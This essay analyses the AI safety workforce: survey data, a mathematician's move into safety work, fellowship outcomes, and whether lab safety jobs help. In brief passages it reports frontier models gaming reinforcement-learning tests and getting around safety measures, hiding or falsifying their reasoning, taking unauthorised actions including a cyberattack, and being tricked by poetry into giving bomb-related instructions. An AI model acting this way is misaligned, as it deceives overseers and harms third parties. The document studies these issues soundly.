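People can also be concerned without knowing the standard arguments, as many of the AI experts in Field's survey seem to have been. Their reasons may include fear of people misusing AI or respect for worried colleagues.

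### How many researchers want more safety work

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. About 70 percent thought society should give safety research higher priority, up from 49 percent in a similar survey in 2016. Depending on the wording of the question, 38 to 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Only about 15 percent of the people contacted replied, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. The answers also predate three years of rapid progress in AI.

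Far fewer work on safety. By Olson's count, only 3.4 percent of staff at four frontier labs do. The count includes all employees, not just researchers, but no plausible correction for this would close the gap.

It is not hypocritical for researchers to want more safety work while doing something else. The survey asked what society should do, and someone can want more cancer research without becoming an oncologist. Suppose 70 percent of a lab's researchers want more safety work, including the 3.4 percent who already do it, and they all think the right share is 10 percent. Another 6.6 percent of the lab's researchers would then have to move, which is about one in ten of the 66.6 percent who want more safety work but do something else. The other nine in ten can consistently stay where they are.

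### Why concerned researchers stay where they are

Some people who are concerned about AI risk do not move into safety work because they cannot find a suitable job. This explains a good deal for students, who face fellowships with acceptance rates below 3 percent. It explains less for the people Grace and colleagues surveyed, because many of them have the research experience that safety organisations say they are short of.

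Others may doubt that they would make a difference. Suppose Leila, an engineer who trains models, believes that one more good safety researcher would lower the chance of human extinction by one in ten million. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected number of lives saved is:

8,000,000,000 / 10,000,000 = 800

Suppose that by moving to safety work, Leila would reduce everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by one in ten million. If she cares about strangers as much as herself, that is a powerful reason to move. Fear for oneself is a poor motive, however likely the catastrophe seems, because one person's work changes their own risk so little. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would, at the same rate, pay $1 for the reduction Leila could achieve.

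The calculation depends on how much Leila could change the total risk, not on whether she puts it at 5 percent or 50 percent. Someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain may see less point in safety work than someone who thinks it unlikely but preventable. The number of lives she saves falls if somebody else would have done the job. If the next-best applicant would have achieved 90 percent as much, Leila saves 80 expected lives by taking it.

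A professor who switches to AI safety may give up more than pay. She may have doctoral students halfway through their degrees, and her reputation may count for little in a new field. She bears these losses soon and with certainty, while the benefit is spread across everyone and may never be visible.

Concerned people also disagree about what would help. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that some insiders think researchers can work out how to control the most advanced models, while others want companies to stop training new ones. An engineer in the second group might campaign for a halt and see a technical safety job as a distraction, or even as helping a company whose training she wants to stop.

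These explanations suggest different remedies. More safety jobs would help people who cannot find one, and retraining grants would help those who cannot afford to switch, but neither would persuade someone who thinks the available work is useless. Nobody seems to have asked a large sample of concerned researchers whether they have ever applied for a safety job and, if so, what happened.

### Jacob Tsimerman

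The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had a lot to lose by changing careers. He won gold at the IMO in 2003 and 2004, the second time with a perfect score, became a professor at the University of Toronto, and won a Fields Medal in July 2026. After the ceremony, someone asked the four winners what they would do next. Tsimerman said he was about to start a job at OpenAI, where he planned to work on safety (Cohen, 2026, *The Math Superstar Who’s Terrified of AI*).

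He had written about the danger a year earlier. In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) sorted the ways AI could kill all or almost all humans into five categories, according to who intends the killing: nobody, states, institutions such as companies, individuals or the AI itself. They illustrated the categories with short stories. In the story where nobody intends to kill, robots gain legal rights and come to dominate the economy. Solar panels for machines then become more profitable than crops, and most people starve.

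Critch and Tsimerman wrote the paper to answer people who hear that AI might cause extinction and ask, "But how?" They also wanted to turn private beliefs about such scenarios into public knowledge, because they thought a person can feel odd being the one to mention them even when everyone privately finds them plausible. If they are right, some researchers may keep quiet and stay in their jobs partly because their colleagues seem unworried.

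A professor gives up much less by publishing a paper than by leaving mathematics, and Tsimerman moved in stages. According to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he had already stopped taking graduate students, cut back on classical research and turned towards AI safety. He thinks mathematicians could help explain how groups of AI agents behave and prove that such systems will not act in unintended ways. "The risks are super high, the stakes are super high," he said, so people need very strong assurance.

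Within weeks his plans changed again, or at least expanded, though he still chose safety work. In September he announced that he was co-founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute in the San Francisco Bay Area and would be its scientific director. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reports that it will develop methods for quantifying AI's risks. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* describes the institute as independent of any company and does not mention whether he had taken up the OpenAI job.

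### Concern and the other possible reasons

The taxonomy paper is good evidence of Tsimerman's concern, because he published it before he won the medal and before AI began to prove important new theorems. When Be Giant asked which of AI's dangers mattered to him, he said "all of them", though his own focus is on making superintelligence safe. People tend to give reasons for their choices that reflect well on them, so the paper is stronger evidence than anything he said after the announcement.

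But he also expected to lose his old job, in a sense. He told Quanta Magazine that AI would be "better than mathematicians at doing math within two years". Mills notes that by November, an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Tsimerman most enjoys solving a hard problem before anyone else. 量子位's *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (2026) describes a post in which he wrote that his main area of research would disappear if someone proved a general form of the Zilber–Pink conjecture. The podcast TOE introduced an interview with him by saying he was grieving even as he left for OpenAI.

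Mathematicians give up less by leaving research if they expect AI to automate it soon. One who expects 20 more good years of research gives up ten times as much as one who expects two. The machine learning professor Luca Ambrogioni compared OpenAI's hiring of Tsimerman to "hiring Lionel Messi as project manager", according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*. The comparison holds only if people continue to do mathematical research.

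But fear of automation cannot explain why Tsimerman chose safety. Ken Ono, another number theorist who had feared AI, left the University of Virginia for an AI company, where he wants to help researchers use AI more creatively. His salary there is similar to his old one, and he also has shares, according to Physics Today's *Ken Ono feared AI. Now he trains it*. Others saw no reason to leave. For Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, a reporter spoke to more than 20 mathematicians at the congress where Tsimerman received his medal and was surprised to find many of them optimistic.

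Winning the Fields Medal also made the move safer. Cohen reports that Tsimerman took leave from Toronto, so he can probably go back, and a Fields medallist will not struggle to find another post if he can't. The mathematician Peter Woit, quoted in BetaKit, observed that mathematics has no larger prize left for him to win. Tsimerman similarly gave up contests after his perfect score at the IMO, because another one could only spoil his record.

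The other three medallists had the same security and had seen the same advances in AI. One planned to keep working on partial differential equations, one wanted to experiment with AI, and one had no idea what she would do. So a Fields Medal and the prospect of automation are not enough to make a mathematician move into safety work. Tsimerman, unlike the others, had written about extinction, though he no doubt differed from them in many other ways.

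BetaKit reports that he told the Toronto Star the best place to work on safety was inside a machine learning lab. Access to unreleased models could also explain why he chose a lab, since a mathematician who wants to be first has a selfish reason to be where the strongest models are. But a capabilities job would have given him the same access, and the institute he co-founded does not belong to a lab.

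OpenAI may well pay more than a university, but he had not chosen his career for money before. As a graduate student, he interned for two months at the trading firm Jane Street and worked part-time for another investment firm. He liked the hard problems and clever colleagues there but preferred the freedom of mathematical research. Some people admired his move to OpenAI, but one mathematics professor, speaking off the record to Coda Story, condemned it in crude terms.

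Concern about AI risk seems to best explain why he chose AI safety. The prospect of automation and the security of having won help explain why he was willing to leave mathematics in 2026.

### What Fields medallists do after winning

Tsimerman's change of subject has precedents among leading mathematicians. In *Prizes and Productivity* (2015), Borjas and Doran compared Fields medallists with contenders, mathematicians of similar standing who did not win. The two groups published at similar rates until the award, but the winners published less afterwards. They were also more likely to take up unfamiliar topics, which accounted for about half of the fall in their output. David Mumford, for example, won in 1974 for work in algebraic geometry and later turned to the study of vision.

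One interpretation is that the medal frees people to explore new fields. A mathematician who is still building a reputation can't spend two years learning one. Tsimerman described feeling this pressure, telling Quanta Magazine that he had "sacrificed enjoyment" to win by giving up small projects he liked for ones that would impress a prize committee.

The comparison is less helpful in Tsimerman's case than it appears, because at 38 he was in his last round of eligibility. Winning gave him fame and a safer way back, but even if he had lost, he would have been free to stop pursuing the prize and his schedule would have been more flexible.

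Timing doesn't settle the matter either. If the medal had held him back, he would probably have changed direction once he knew he had won, in January 2026. But AI's mathematical ability improved sharply in the same months, which would also have hastened a move by someone already worried. In addition, Borjas and Doran studied what mathematicians published, and taking up a new research topic is a smaller step than taking a job at a company.

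His story shows that a person with outstanding alternatives can choose safety work, but not how often such people do. One of the four 2026 medallists made this choice, and with so few people, the underlying rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 80 percent. His case is also well known because he moved, whereas a medallist who was just as worried but went back to number theory would not have made the news.

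### Concern inside the frontier labs

In late July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter calling for the United States to build the means to pause or slow AI development. BetaKit reports that Tsimerman welcomed the letter. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that more than 1,000 people backed a petition on "pacing the frontier", which is apparently the same letter. Curi also reports that signers of such letters include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

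Most of these people probably did not work on safety. Even if everyone in Olson's March count of safety staff signed, more than 600 signatories had other jobs, unless the safety teams had grown a great deal by July or many signatories did safety work elsewhere in Google. Signing a letter takes little effort, but signing publicly can annoy an employer, so it is better evidence of concern than an anonymous survey answer.

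Mills's report in November, based on more than two dozen sources, suggests that worry had deepened. Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. One reason is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for passing tests. More capable models are better at passing by cheating, sometimes by getting around safety measures. Another reason is that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a false account of it, which makes them harder to monitor. Mills does not say how many employees share these fears, and people who talk to a reporter about safety are likely to be more worried than their colleagues.

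Few people are known to have quit over such concerns. The only one Curi names is Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned and publicly criticised the company's safety practices. Several colleagues endorsed what he said but were still working there. OpenAI also fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, but being fired isn't evidence that they wanted to leave. Neither Curi nor Mills says how many people have left, or how many have moved from capabilities to safety work within a lab.

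The known cases are one resignation, several colleagues who agreed but stayed, and more than 1,000 petition supporters whose later careers nobody seems to have traced. This doesn't show that everyone else stayed in their jobs, because a researcher can move quietly to a safety team in the same lab without leaving a public record. Nor does every resignation add someone to the safety field, since some researchers leave to rest or start a company.

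Some of those who stay are trying to change their companies. Curi reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the company's researchers had criticised. Researchers and other employees also say they helped persuade OpenAI to work with state lawmakers. The company later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. An OpenAI spokesperson said instead that the company's policies follow from how fast its technology is advancing.

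If the employees are right, their influence comes from being hard to replace. A lab has reason to listen to a researcher it needs while she might still leave, and much less once she has gone. An engineer it could replace in a month has little leverage. The best researchers therefore have the strongest case for staying, so the fact that few of them resign is only weak evidence that they are unconcerned.

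## Programmes that recruit and train people for safety work

People who decide to move into AI safety seldom go straight into a job, because employers want evidence that they can do safety research and few universities teach it. Several non-profits run courses and fellowships to prepare them. People in the field call this work field-building. MATS, the largest research fellowship, has published more than most about what its fellows do afterwards.

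### From an introductory course to a job

Many people start with an online introduction to the main arguments and research problems, such as the courses run by BlueDot Impact. Some then join a research project through SPAR or AI Safety Camp, or learn engineering skills in ARENA's training programme. A full-time fellowship usually comes next, followed by a job, a PhD or a grant for independent research.

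In summer 2026, MATS offered its fellows 12 weeks with a mentor, a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 of computing power, housing and meals. About three quarters of its fellows stay on for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, MATS's co-director Ryan Kidd said that employers want a finished piece of work and a reference from someone they trust. He said fellows can leave with both, and that having passed a demanding selection process also helps them get jobs.

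Few people seem to go through every stage. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked at the online profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine fellowships. Only 12 percent had done another fellowship beforehand, and 11 percent did another afterwards. The true shares may be higher, because people tend to leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles.

MATS welcomes people who have never worked in machine learning, but in practice applicants need some research to show. An olympiad medallist who has only taken courses and entered contests would probably have to complete a project first.

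### More fellows than the field has staff

AI safety research fellowships were expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. Competition for places is strong. MATS received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 programme and made 126 offers, an offer rate of 5.7 percent (MATS, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*). *Ryan Kidd's Quick takes* (2025) put the growth in MATS applications at 70 percent a year. Applications to BlueDot were multiplying by 4.7 each year.

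These numbers are hard to reconcile with the size and growth of the field. On a narrow definition, AI safety had the equivalent of roughly 1,400 to 1,500 full-time staff in late 2026. If 80 percent of the year's fellows took full-time jobs in the field, it would gain 1,600 to 2,000 people and more than double in size. At the 25 to 40 percent annual growth estimated earlier, it adds only about 350 to 600 people a year.

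Part of the difference exists because some people do two fellowships, some return to a degree, and others join organisations that the narrow definition leaves out. But unless the field has started to grow much faster, a large share of the 2026 fellows will not find a full-time job at a safety organisation within a year.

### What MATS alumni do afterwards

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46 percent) replied. Of those who replied, 78 percent were doing alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Forty-nine percent of respondents did this research in a job or internship, and 29 percent did it independently.

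A response rate of 46 percent implies about 157 alumni, so roughly 85 did not reply. About 56 of the 72 who did reply were doing alignment research. If x is the share of the other 85 who were doing it too, the share among all alumni is:

(56 + 85x) / 157

The true share is 36 percent if none of the people who didn't answer the survey were working in the field, 63 percent if half of them were, and 90 percent if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely. People who have left the field have less reason to answer a safety fellowship's survey, so the true share is probably below the 78 percent found among respondents, but some successful researchers also ignore surveys.

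A smaller follow-up had less encouraging results. MATS contacted 36 people about five months after they finished its extension in July 2024, and 18 replied. Eleven worked full-time on safety, three had no job, and one had joined a frontier lab in a technical role outside safety. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join one and did so. Their mentors had endorsed them for the extension, so they were probably stronger than the average fellow.

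The next large survey, in the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 replies, 106 of which MATS broke down by cohort. About 95 percent of those 106 respondents were working at an AI safety organisation, yet MATS's written summary gives a range of 50 to 80 percent or more. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were the most likely to reply. It gives no response rate, so we cannot calculate bounds like those for 2024.

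MATS now advertises that about 80 percent of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. It specifies elsewhere that this figure covers people who graduated before 2025. About 10 percent have co-founded AI safety start-ups. Clay also found roughly 80 percent for the nine fellowships together, but judged who counted as working in AI safety quickly and without a formal definition. A third of the people in Clay's sample came from MATS, so the two figures are not independent.

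### Skill, contacts and credentials

In the 2025 survey, alumni also reported how MATS had helped them. They mentioned greater research or technical skill most often, 32 times. They mentioned a stronger résumé 30 times, professional contacts 24 times, a reference from a mentor 21 times and individual support from MATS staff 13 times.

Alumni named no single benefit of MATS more often than skill. MATS writes in its own summary that contacts and résumés "dominate the list" and that alumni named skill less often. That is fair only if related benefits are grouped, since résumé, contacts and references together had 75 mentions, more than twice as many as skill. In 2024, too, when asked how MATS had helped them in hiring rounds, more alumni mentioned research or technical skill (49 percent) than credentials that employers could easily recognise (38 percent).

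The difference matters because a gain in skill usually does more for the field than a reference or a contact. But alumni may not know which benefit helped them most. An alumna knows she learned to run experiments, but may never find out that her mentor's phone call got her the interview.

### Why the surveys do not show what MATS changed

Even a survey that every fellow answered could not separate the effect of MATS from the effect of selection, because the programme accepts about one in eighteen applicants, and the applicants are already interested in AI safety.

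In the 2024 survey, about 30 percent of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. This suggests that they were already keen, but it doesn't show whether they needed the programme to enter the field. People willing to work unpaid for months might well have found another way in, or they may have been willing because they had no other way to get a mentor.

MATS also asked alumni how the programme had affected their publications. Of those asked, 78 percent said the work "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, and another 10 percent said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months. The 78 percent figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers, and someone could answer "possibly" while thinking the work would most likely have happened anyway.

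Founders gave the most striking answers. One respondent wrote that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, would not exist without MATS. The founder of Timaeus, another research organisation, thought that something like its research agenda would have appeared anyway, but over a year later. Founders know their own histories better than outsiders do, but their gratitude to the programme may bias their answers, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

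### Estimating what a programme adds

The effect of a programme depends on how it changes the chances of different careers:

E = N × [(p₁ − p₀) − h(q₁ − q₀)]

N is the number of people trained. Each of them has a probability p₁ of doing safety work after the programme, and would have had a probability p₀ of doing it without the programme. The corresponding probabilities for capabilities work are q₁ and q₀. The ratio h is the harm done by one extra person in capabilities work divided by the good done by one extra person in safety work. E is the number of extra safety researchers, after subtracting the harm from extra capabilities work.

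The table applies this to a programme of 120 people, 80 percent of whom do safety work afterwards and 5 percent capabilities work. The other inputs are illustrative.

| Safety work without the programme | Capabilities work without the programme | Harm of one capabilities worker (h) | Effect (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3% | 1 | 45.6 |
| 60% | 3% | 1 | 21.6 |
| 75% | 3% | 1 | 3.6 |
| 60% | 3% | 5 | 12.0 |
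| 75% | 3% | 5 | −6.0 |
| 60% | 15% | 1 | 36.0 |

Every row has the same 80 percent placement rate, but the effect ranges from a gain of about 46 people to a loss of 6. In the last row, many fellows would otherwise have gone into capabilities work, so the programme also does good by keeping them out of it. A programme that recruits machine-learning engineers is more likely to resemble the last row than one that recruits philosophy students.

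The cost of each extra safety researcher also depends on p₀. At $27,000 a person, stipends and computing for 120 fellows come to about $3.2 million. If p₀ is 60 percent, the programme brings 24 extra people into safety work at about $135,000 each. If p₀ is 75 percent, the programme brings in six, at about $540,000 each. Housing, offices, staff and the extension would raise both figures.

The formula leaves out how early people start. Suppose all 96 fellows who do safety work would have done it anyway, but the programme let them start six months sooner. It would add 48 years of work, about as much as five people would do in ten-year careers. That may matter a lot to someone who expects the most dangerous period to come within a few years.

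The formula also counts graduates who take posts that equally good applicants would otherwise have filled. Founders avoid this problem because they create posts for other people. If MATS made even a few organisations possible, those could matter more than all its other placements.

### A study at the admission cut-off

No major AI safety fellowship seems to have published a comparison of its fellows with the applicants it turned away, although MATS has the records to make one. In summer 2026, its mentors ranked 189 applicants. MATS made offers to 126 of them and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

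Each MATS mentor ranks applicants separately, so there is no single cut-off score. A researcher could instead compare the last people on each mentor's list to receive offers with the first people on the waiting list. She should choose the outcome to measure in advance, for example full-time safety work 18 months after the decision. Much of this information is public, so an assistant who doesn't know who was admitted could look it up for both groups without relying on surveys. MATS would need a legal and ethical basis for using old applications this way.

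Some people on the waiting list will have got in when others declined. To allow for this, the researcher can divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in attendance. Suppose 95 percent of those with an initial offer attended, compared with 30 percent of those on the waiting list, and that safety work was 10 percentage points more common in the first group. The estimated effect of attending is:

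10 / (0.95 − 0.30) ≈ 15 percentage points

One cohort is too small to settle the question. If 60 percent of the people on the waiting list went on to do safety work, a comparison of 63 people on each side would reliably detect only a difference of about 22 points or more. Four cohorts of that size would lower that to about 12 points. MATS now runs three fellowships a year, so it could collect enough applicants in less than two years, and data from older cohorts could provide results sooner.

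Many people on the MATS waiting list will join another fellowship, so a study that compares them with MATS participants would measure the benefit of MATS over the next-best programme. If every fellowship ran the same study, each might appear to make little difference, even if the field would be much smaller with none of them.

Like any comparison at a cut-off, the study would reveal little about the strongest fellows. That would be a serious gap if, as some people in field-building think, a few outstanding fellows produce most of a programme's value. But outstanding applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help. An olympiad medallist with two published safety papers may do excellent work after a fellowship, but she would probably have done much of it anyway. To learn more about people like her, a programme would have to choose some of its strong applicants by lottery.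 Mentors, who volunteer their time and choose whom to work with, might not accept this.

### Recruits who go into capabilities work

A fellowship that teaches people to run experiments on large models also prepares them for jobs that make those models more capable. In the 2024 survey, one of the 72 respondents worked on capabilities. MATS disclosed two more people who did, whose replies arrived too late for the statistics. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, though one also did alignment work. The third worked at an incubator for start-ups meant to improve safety, which does not seem like much of a loss to the field.

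Clay estimated that about 4.5 percent of the fellows in the sample, around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Some of them may do policy or security work, so the share in capabilities work could be lower. Surveys probably miss some fellows who build models, since they may not want to tell a safety fellowship about that work.

Defenders of these programmes reply that safety is a much smaller field, so each person counts for more there. If 20,000 people worked on capabilities and 1,500 on safety, a programme that sent 300 people into each would expand the capabilities field by 1.5 percent and the safety field by 20 percent. This argument is good if the outcome depends on the balance between the two fields, but weaker if the danger comes from the speed of progress, because then every capabilities researcher shortens the time available. It also treats people as interchangeable,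 when a few exceptional researchers could speed up a lab far more than the same number of average ones.

Job titles also don't show whether safety research itself advances capabilities. In the podcast interview, Kidd said that "all safety work is capabilities work". His example was training on human feedback, a method that safety researchers helped to develop and that made chatbots useful enough to sell. Kidd was undecided about whether that research had sped up progress unnecessarily, and thought that someone else would soon have done it anyway. If he is right about the overlap, h(q₁ − q₀) understates the harm, because some of it comes from alumni whom the formula counts as safety researchers.

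### Good applicants turned away

The low acceptance rate means that programmes reject people who could do the work. When MATS still accepted about 15 percent of applicants, Kidd wrote that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers, and that some already had experience in AI safety. The offer rate has since fallen to about a third of that.

In summer 2026, 804 applicants reached the mentors, and 638 of these applicants had chosen experimental research as one of their tracks. Mentors interviewed or gave a work test to 519, and ranked 189. The 63 people on the waiting list had been ranked, so at least one mentor wanted each of them. Admitting them all would have increased the number of fellows by half without adding mentors, so each fellow might have learned less.

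Applying also takes time, though much less than the fellowships themselves. MATS says applying to its autumn 2026 programme takes one to two hours. If each of the 2,203 summer applicants took an hour and a half, and the 519 who went further each took another ten hours, the total was about 8,500 hours, or nearly five years of full-time work. That is 67 hours per offer, compared with roughly 480 hours in a 12-week fellowship.

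The greater harm is to the field, when a rejected applicant gives up. Kidd thinks that without MATS, junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a city with many safety researchers and hope that somebody answers their emails. A determined person may do that after a rejection, or apply again. But someone with an offer from a trading firm has little reason to wait. Exceptional people have the best alternatives, so they are less likely to apply again if a programme rejects them by mistake.

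Programmes could reduce this loss with little extra work by telling applicants on the waiting list how close they came to being accepted and, with their permission, passing their applications to other fellowships. MATS has expanded to three fellowships a year, which gives people more chances to apply.

### Generalists and senior people

Safety organisations also need people to manage projects, hire staff, run finances and award grants, but most fellowships select and train researchers. In summer 2026, applicants to MATS could choose from five tracks: experimental research, theory, technical governance, policy and strategy, and computing infrastructure. None was for managers or founders. Of the 126 people who received offers, 107 had included experimental research among their choices.

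Kidd expects demand to shift towards "amplifiers", people who make a research team more productive by managing it well. He says they are already the most sought-after staff at organisations with 10 to 30 employees, and that AI coding tools will make them even more important. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders to its autumn 2026 programme, which ended in early December, so there are no results yet.

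Generalists may not all need a fellowship. An accountant already knows accounting, and an introductory course may teach her enough about AI safety to work for a research organisation. Someone who decides which research to fund needs to know the field much better, so a few months alongside researchers could be as useful to them as to a future scientist.

Established researchers are also scarce in these programmes. The median MATS fellow is 27, and about 15 percent already have a PhD. Kidd reports that people who arrive with research experience do much better on average, so older applicants might be especially worth recruiting. But the summer stipend works out to $65,000 a year, a small fraction of what an experienced machine-learning researcher can earn. A professor may also be unwilling to become a trainee. A funder could instead pay such people to change what they study while they keep their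 jobs.

### What it costs to redirect an established scientist

The best evidence on such payments comes from American medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how scientists responded when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of biomedical research, invited proposals on particular topics. Each competition set aside about $2–3 million for a narrow subject, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children.

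Scientists reveal what a change of direction costs them by whether they enter. In a simplified form, a scientist enters if:

P × G > c(d)

P is the chance of winning, G is the size of the grant, d is the distance between the topic and the scientist's earlier work, and c(d) is the cost of moving that far, expressed in grant money. A one-in-five chance of winning $2.5 million is worth $500,000 on average, so a scientist will enter only if changing topic costs her less than that. In the full model, scientists also consider how many rivals will enter.

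According to Myers's *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019), a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million in research funding to change the direction of their work by 30 percent, a common size of change in the data. That is more than the NIH gives in any of its usual grants. The abstract of a 2018 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the cost of a one-standard-deviation change, which it called "qualitatively small", at an extra $1 million a year. These sums pay for staff and equipment, so they are not directly comparable to a salary.

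The similarity between the topic and a person's past work affected whether they applied much more than money did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1 percent for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

Myers tested whether the grants changed what scientists studied by comparing applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their work was closer to the topic the NIH had asked for. Both effects faded after four to five years.

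A machine-learning professor might find it easier to switch to safety than a biologist would to switch diseases. Her computers and programming skills would still be useful, and so would much of what her students know. A number theorist would have more to learn. Researchers worried about AI might also accept less money to change direction, whereas few biologists have a comparable reason to prefer a topic chosen by the NIH.

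Like fellowships, safety grants will mostly attract people whose work is already close to safety and who have the least to change. A professor who studies why image classifiers fail may take a safety grant, describe her next paper a little differently and carry on as before. The money may still help by letting her do more of that work. Myers found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for their extra cost.

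Myers also points out that hardly any major funder pays scientists just to change their focus, since grants almost always have to produce results. A safety funder could offer a year's support for reading, retraining and small trial projects, and judge the grant by what the researcher works on five years later, by which time the effect of the NIH's grants had worn off.

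## Whether safety jobs at AI companies add to safety

Olson counted 373 safety staff at four frontier labs, equivalent to about a quarter of the estimated 1,400 to 1,500 people in the field on a narrow definition. If the field has 1,450 people, including all 373, and a safety job at a lab does half as much good as one elsewhere, the field achieves as much as about 1,260 people would outside the labs. If a lab job does twice as much good, the field achieves as much as about 1,820 would.

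People who want to reduce the risk from AI disagree about whether safety jobs at AI companies help. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, written in 2024 by the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, suggested that some readers take lab jobs because much important safety, governance and security work happens there. Critics reply that the labs are creating the danger, and that a respected safety team makes them look more careful than they are.

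### Access to the strongest models

Lab staff work with models months ahead of anything the public can use, as Chandar and Frazier (2026) point out in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*. They add that the median OpenAI researcher has AI agents that do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day of human labour. A safety researcher with such help might achieve much more than she could at a university, though the agents also speed up her colleagues who work on capabilities.

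Some discoveries can only be made by people inside AI companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that models in internal tests at OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions in 2026, including a cyberattack on the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. The victim of an attack can report it, but only people with access to the model and its training history can properly investigate why it happened.

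Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, described a smaller example to Tom Reed, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. In about 2022, his DeepMind team had a model called Sparrow that was fairly good at answering factual questions without being racist. After they trained it to write poetry, its factual answers still weren't racist, but it readily wrote racist poems. An outsider could have noticed the poems, but Irving's team knew exactly what they had changed in the training.

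Outsiders do get some access, however. Joseph Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, reports that its model transparency team tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. Others have no special access but still find serious faults in models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) mentions academics in Italy who used poetry to trick a model into giving bomb-related instructions.

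Other research needs no advanced model. At OpenAI, Irving hired Beth Barnes, now the head of METR, who ran experiments on debate, a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two people argued about the answer to a physics problem in front of a judge who had not seen the problem. Barnes fixed several flaws in the method but got stuck on one. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the mistake in it. According to the transcript published by 80,000 Hours, Irving thinks nobody has a good solution yet. A university could have run the same experiments because all the debaters were human, but OpenAI was the employer that brought Irving and Barnes together to run them.

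Irving also argues that researchers cannot learn from today's best models what will happen once models surpass the people supervising them. Resolution, the non-profit he co-founded, plans to study that change with mathematical models and small experiments. Theory about systems that do not exist yet could miss what turns out to matter, but a mathematician gives up little by doing this work outside a lab.

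### Findings that reach products

A researcher at an AI company can take a result straight to the team that trains the company's next model. Safety-minded people who leave OpenAI tend to go to Anthropic or new ventures, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) argues that their discoveries there will have limited direct effect on OpenAI's models.

Whether safety jobs at AI companies add to safety depends on how freely the companies share their findings. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published early work on training models with human feedback, and their rivals adopted the method. Companies now seem to be sharing less. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found some evidence of a broad fall in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, which was particularly steep at DeepMind. Semafor's *Laude Institute ramps efforts to bring more AI research to light* (2025) also reports that technology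 companies are publishing less as competition in AI intensifies.

If labs keep most of their research secret, someone who wants to make a particular lab's models safer has more reason to work there. But her discoveries then do less for other labs' models, so the job adds less to safety overall. She may also have to leave her best ideas behind when she changes employer.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* also found that companies dominate the citations to research on safety and reliability. This shows that lab research has been influential, but it is weak evidence about what someone who joins a lab in 2026 will be able to publish, because older papers have had more time to collect citations and many of them date from when the labs were more open.

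Outsiders can influence products too. Irving believes AISI has already strengthened the labs' protections by providing independent research. He was its chief scientist, so he knows the work well but is not a neutral judge of it.

### Safety methods that also raise capabilities

Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic see no inherent conflict between safety and capabilities. Nolan reports that they argue more powerful models usually follow people's intentions better, though the consequences can be worse when they don't. Critics worry that safety methods bring dangerous systems closer when they also improve the product, as training on human feedback did.

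A rough calculation shows how large this side effect would have to be to outweigh the benefit. Suppose 1,500 safety workers lower the risk of catastrophe by R each year, and 20,000 capabilities workers produce each year's progress in AI. Each year, an average safety worker then lowers the risk by R/1,500, while an average capabilities worker brings dangerous systems forward by 1/20,000 of a year. The safety field loses that much preparation time, in which it would have lowered the risk by R/20,000.

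Now consider a new safety hire at a lab. Let s be her contribution to safety compared with an average safety worker's, and a her contribution to capabilities compared with an average capabilities worker's. She does more good than harm if:

s/1,500 > a/20,000, which means s > 0.075a

Even if she accidentally helped capabilities as much as a full-time capabilities worker (a = 1), she would need to be only 7.5 percent as useful as an average safety worker. The size of the risk (R) cancels out, so people who disagree about it can agree on this result.

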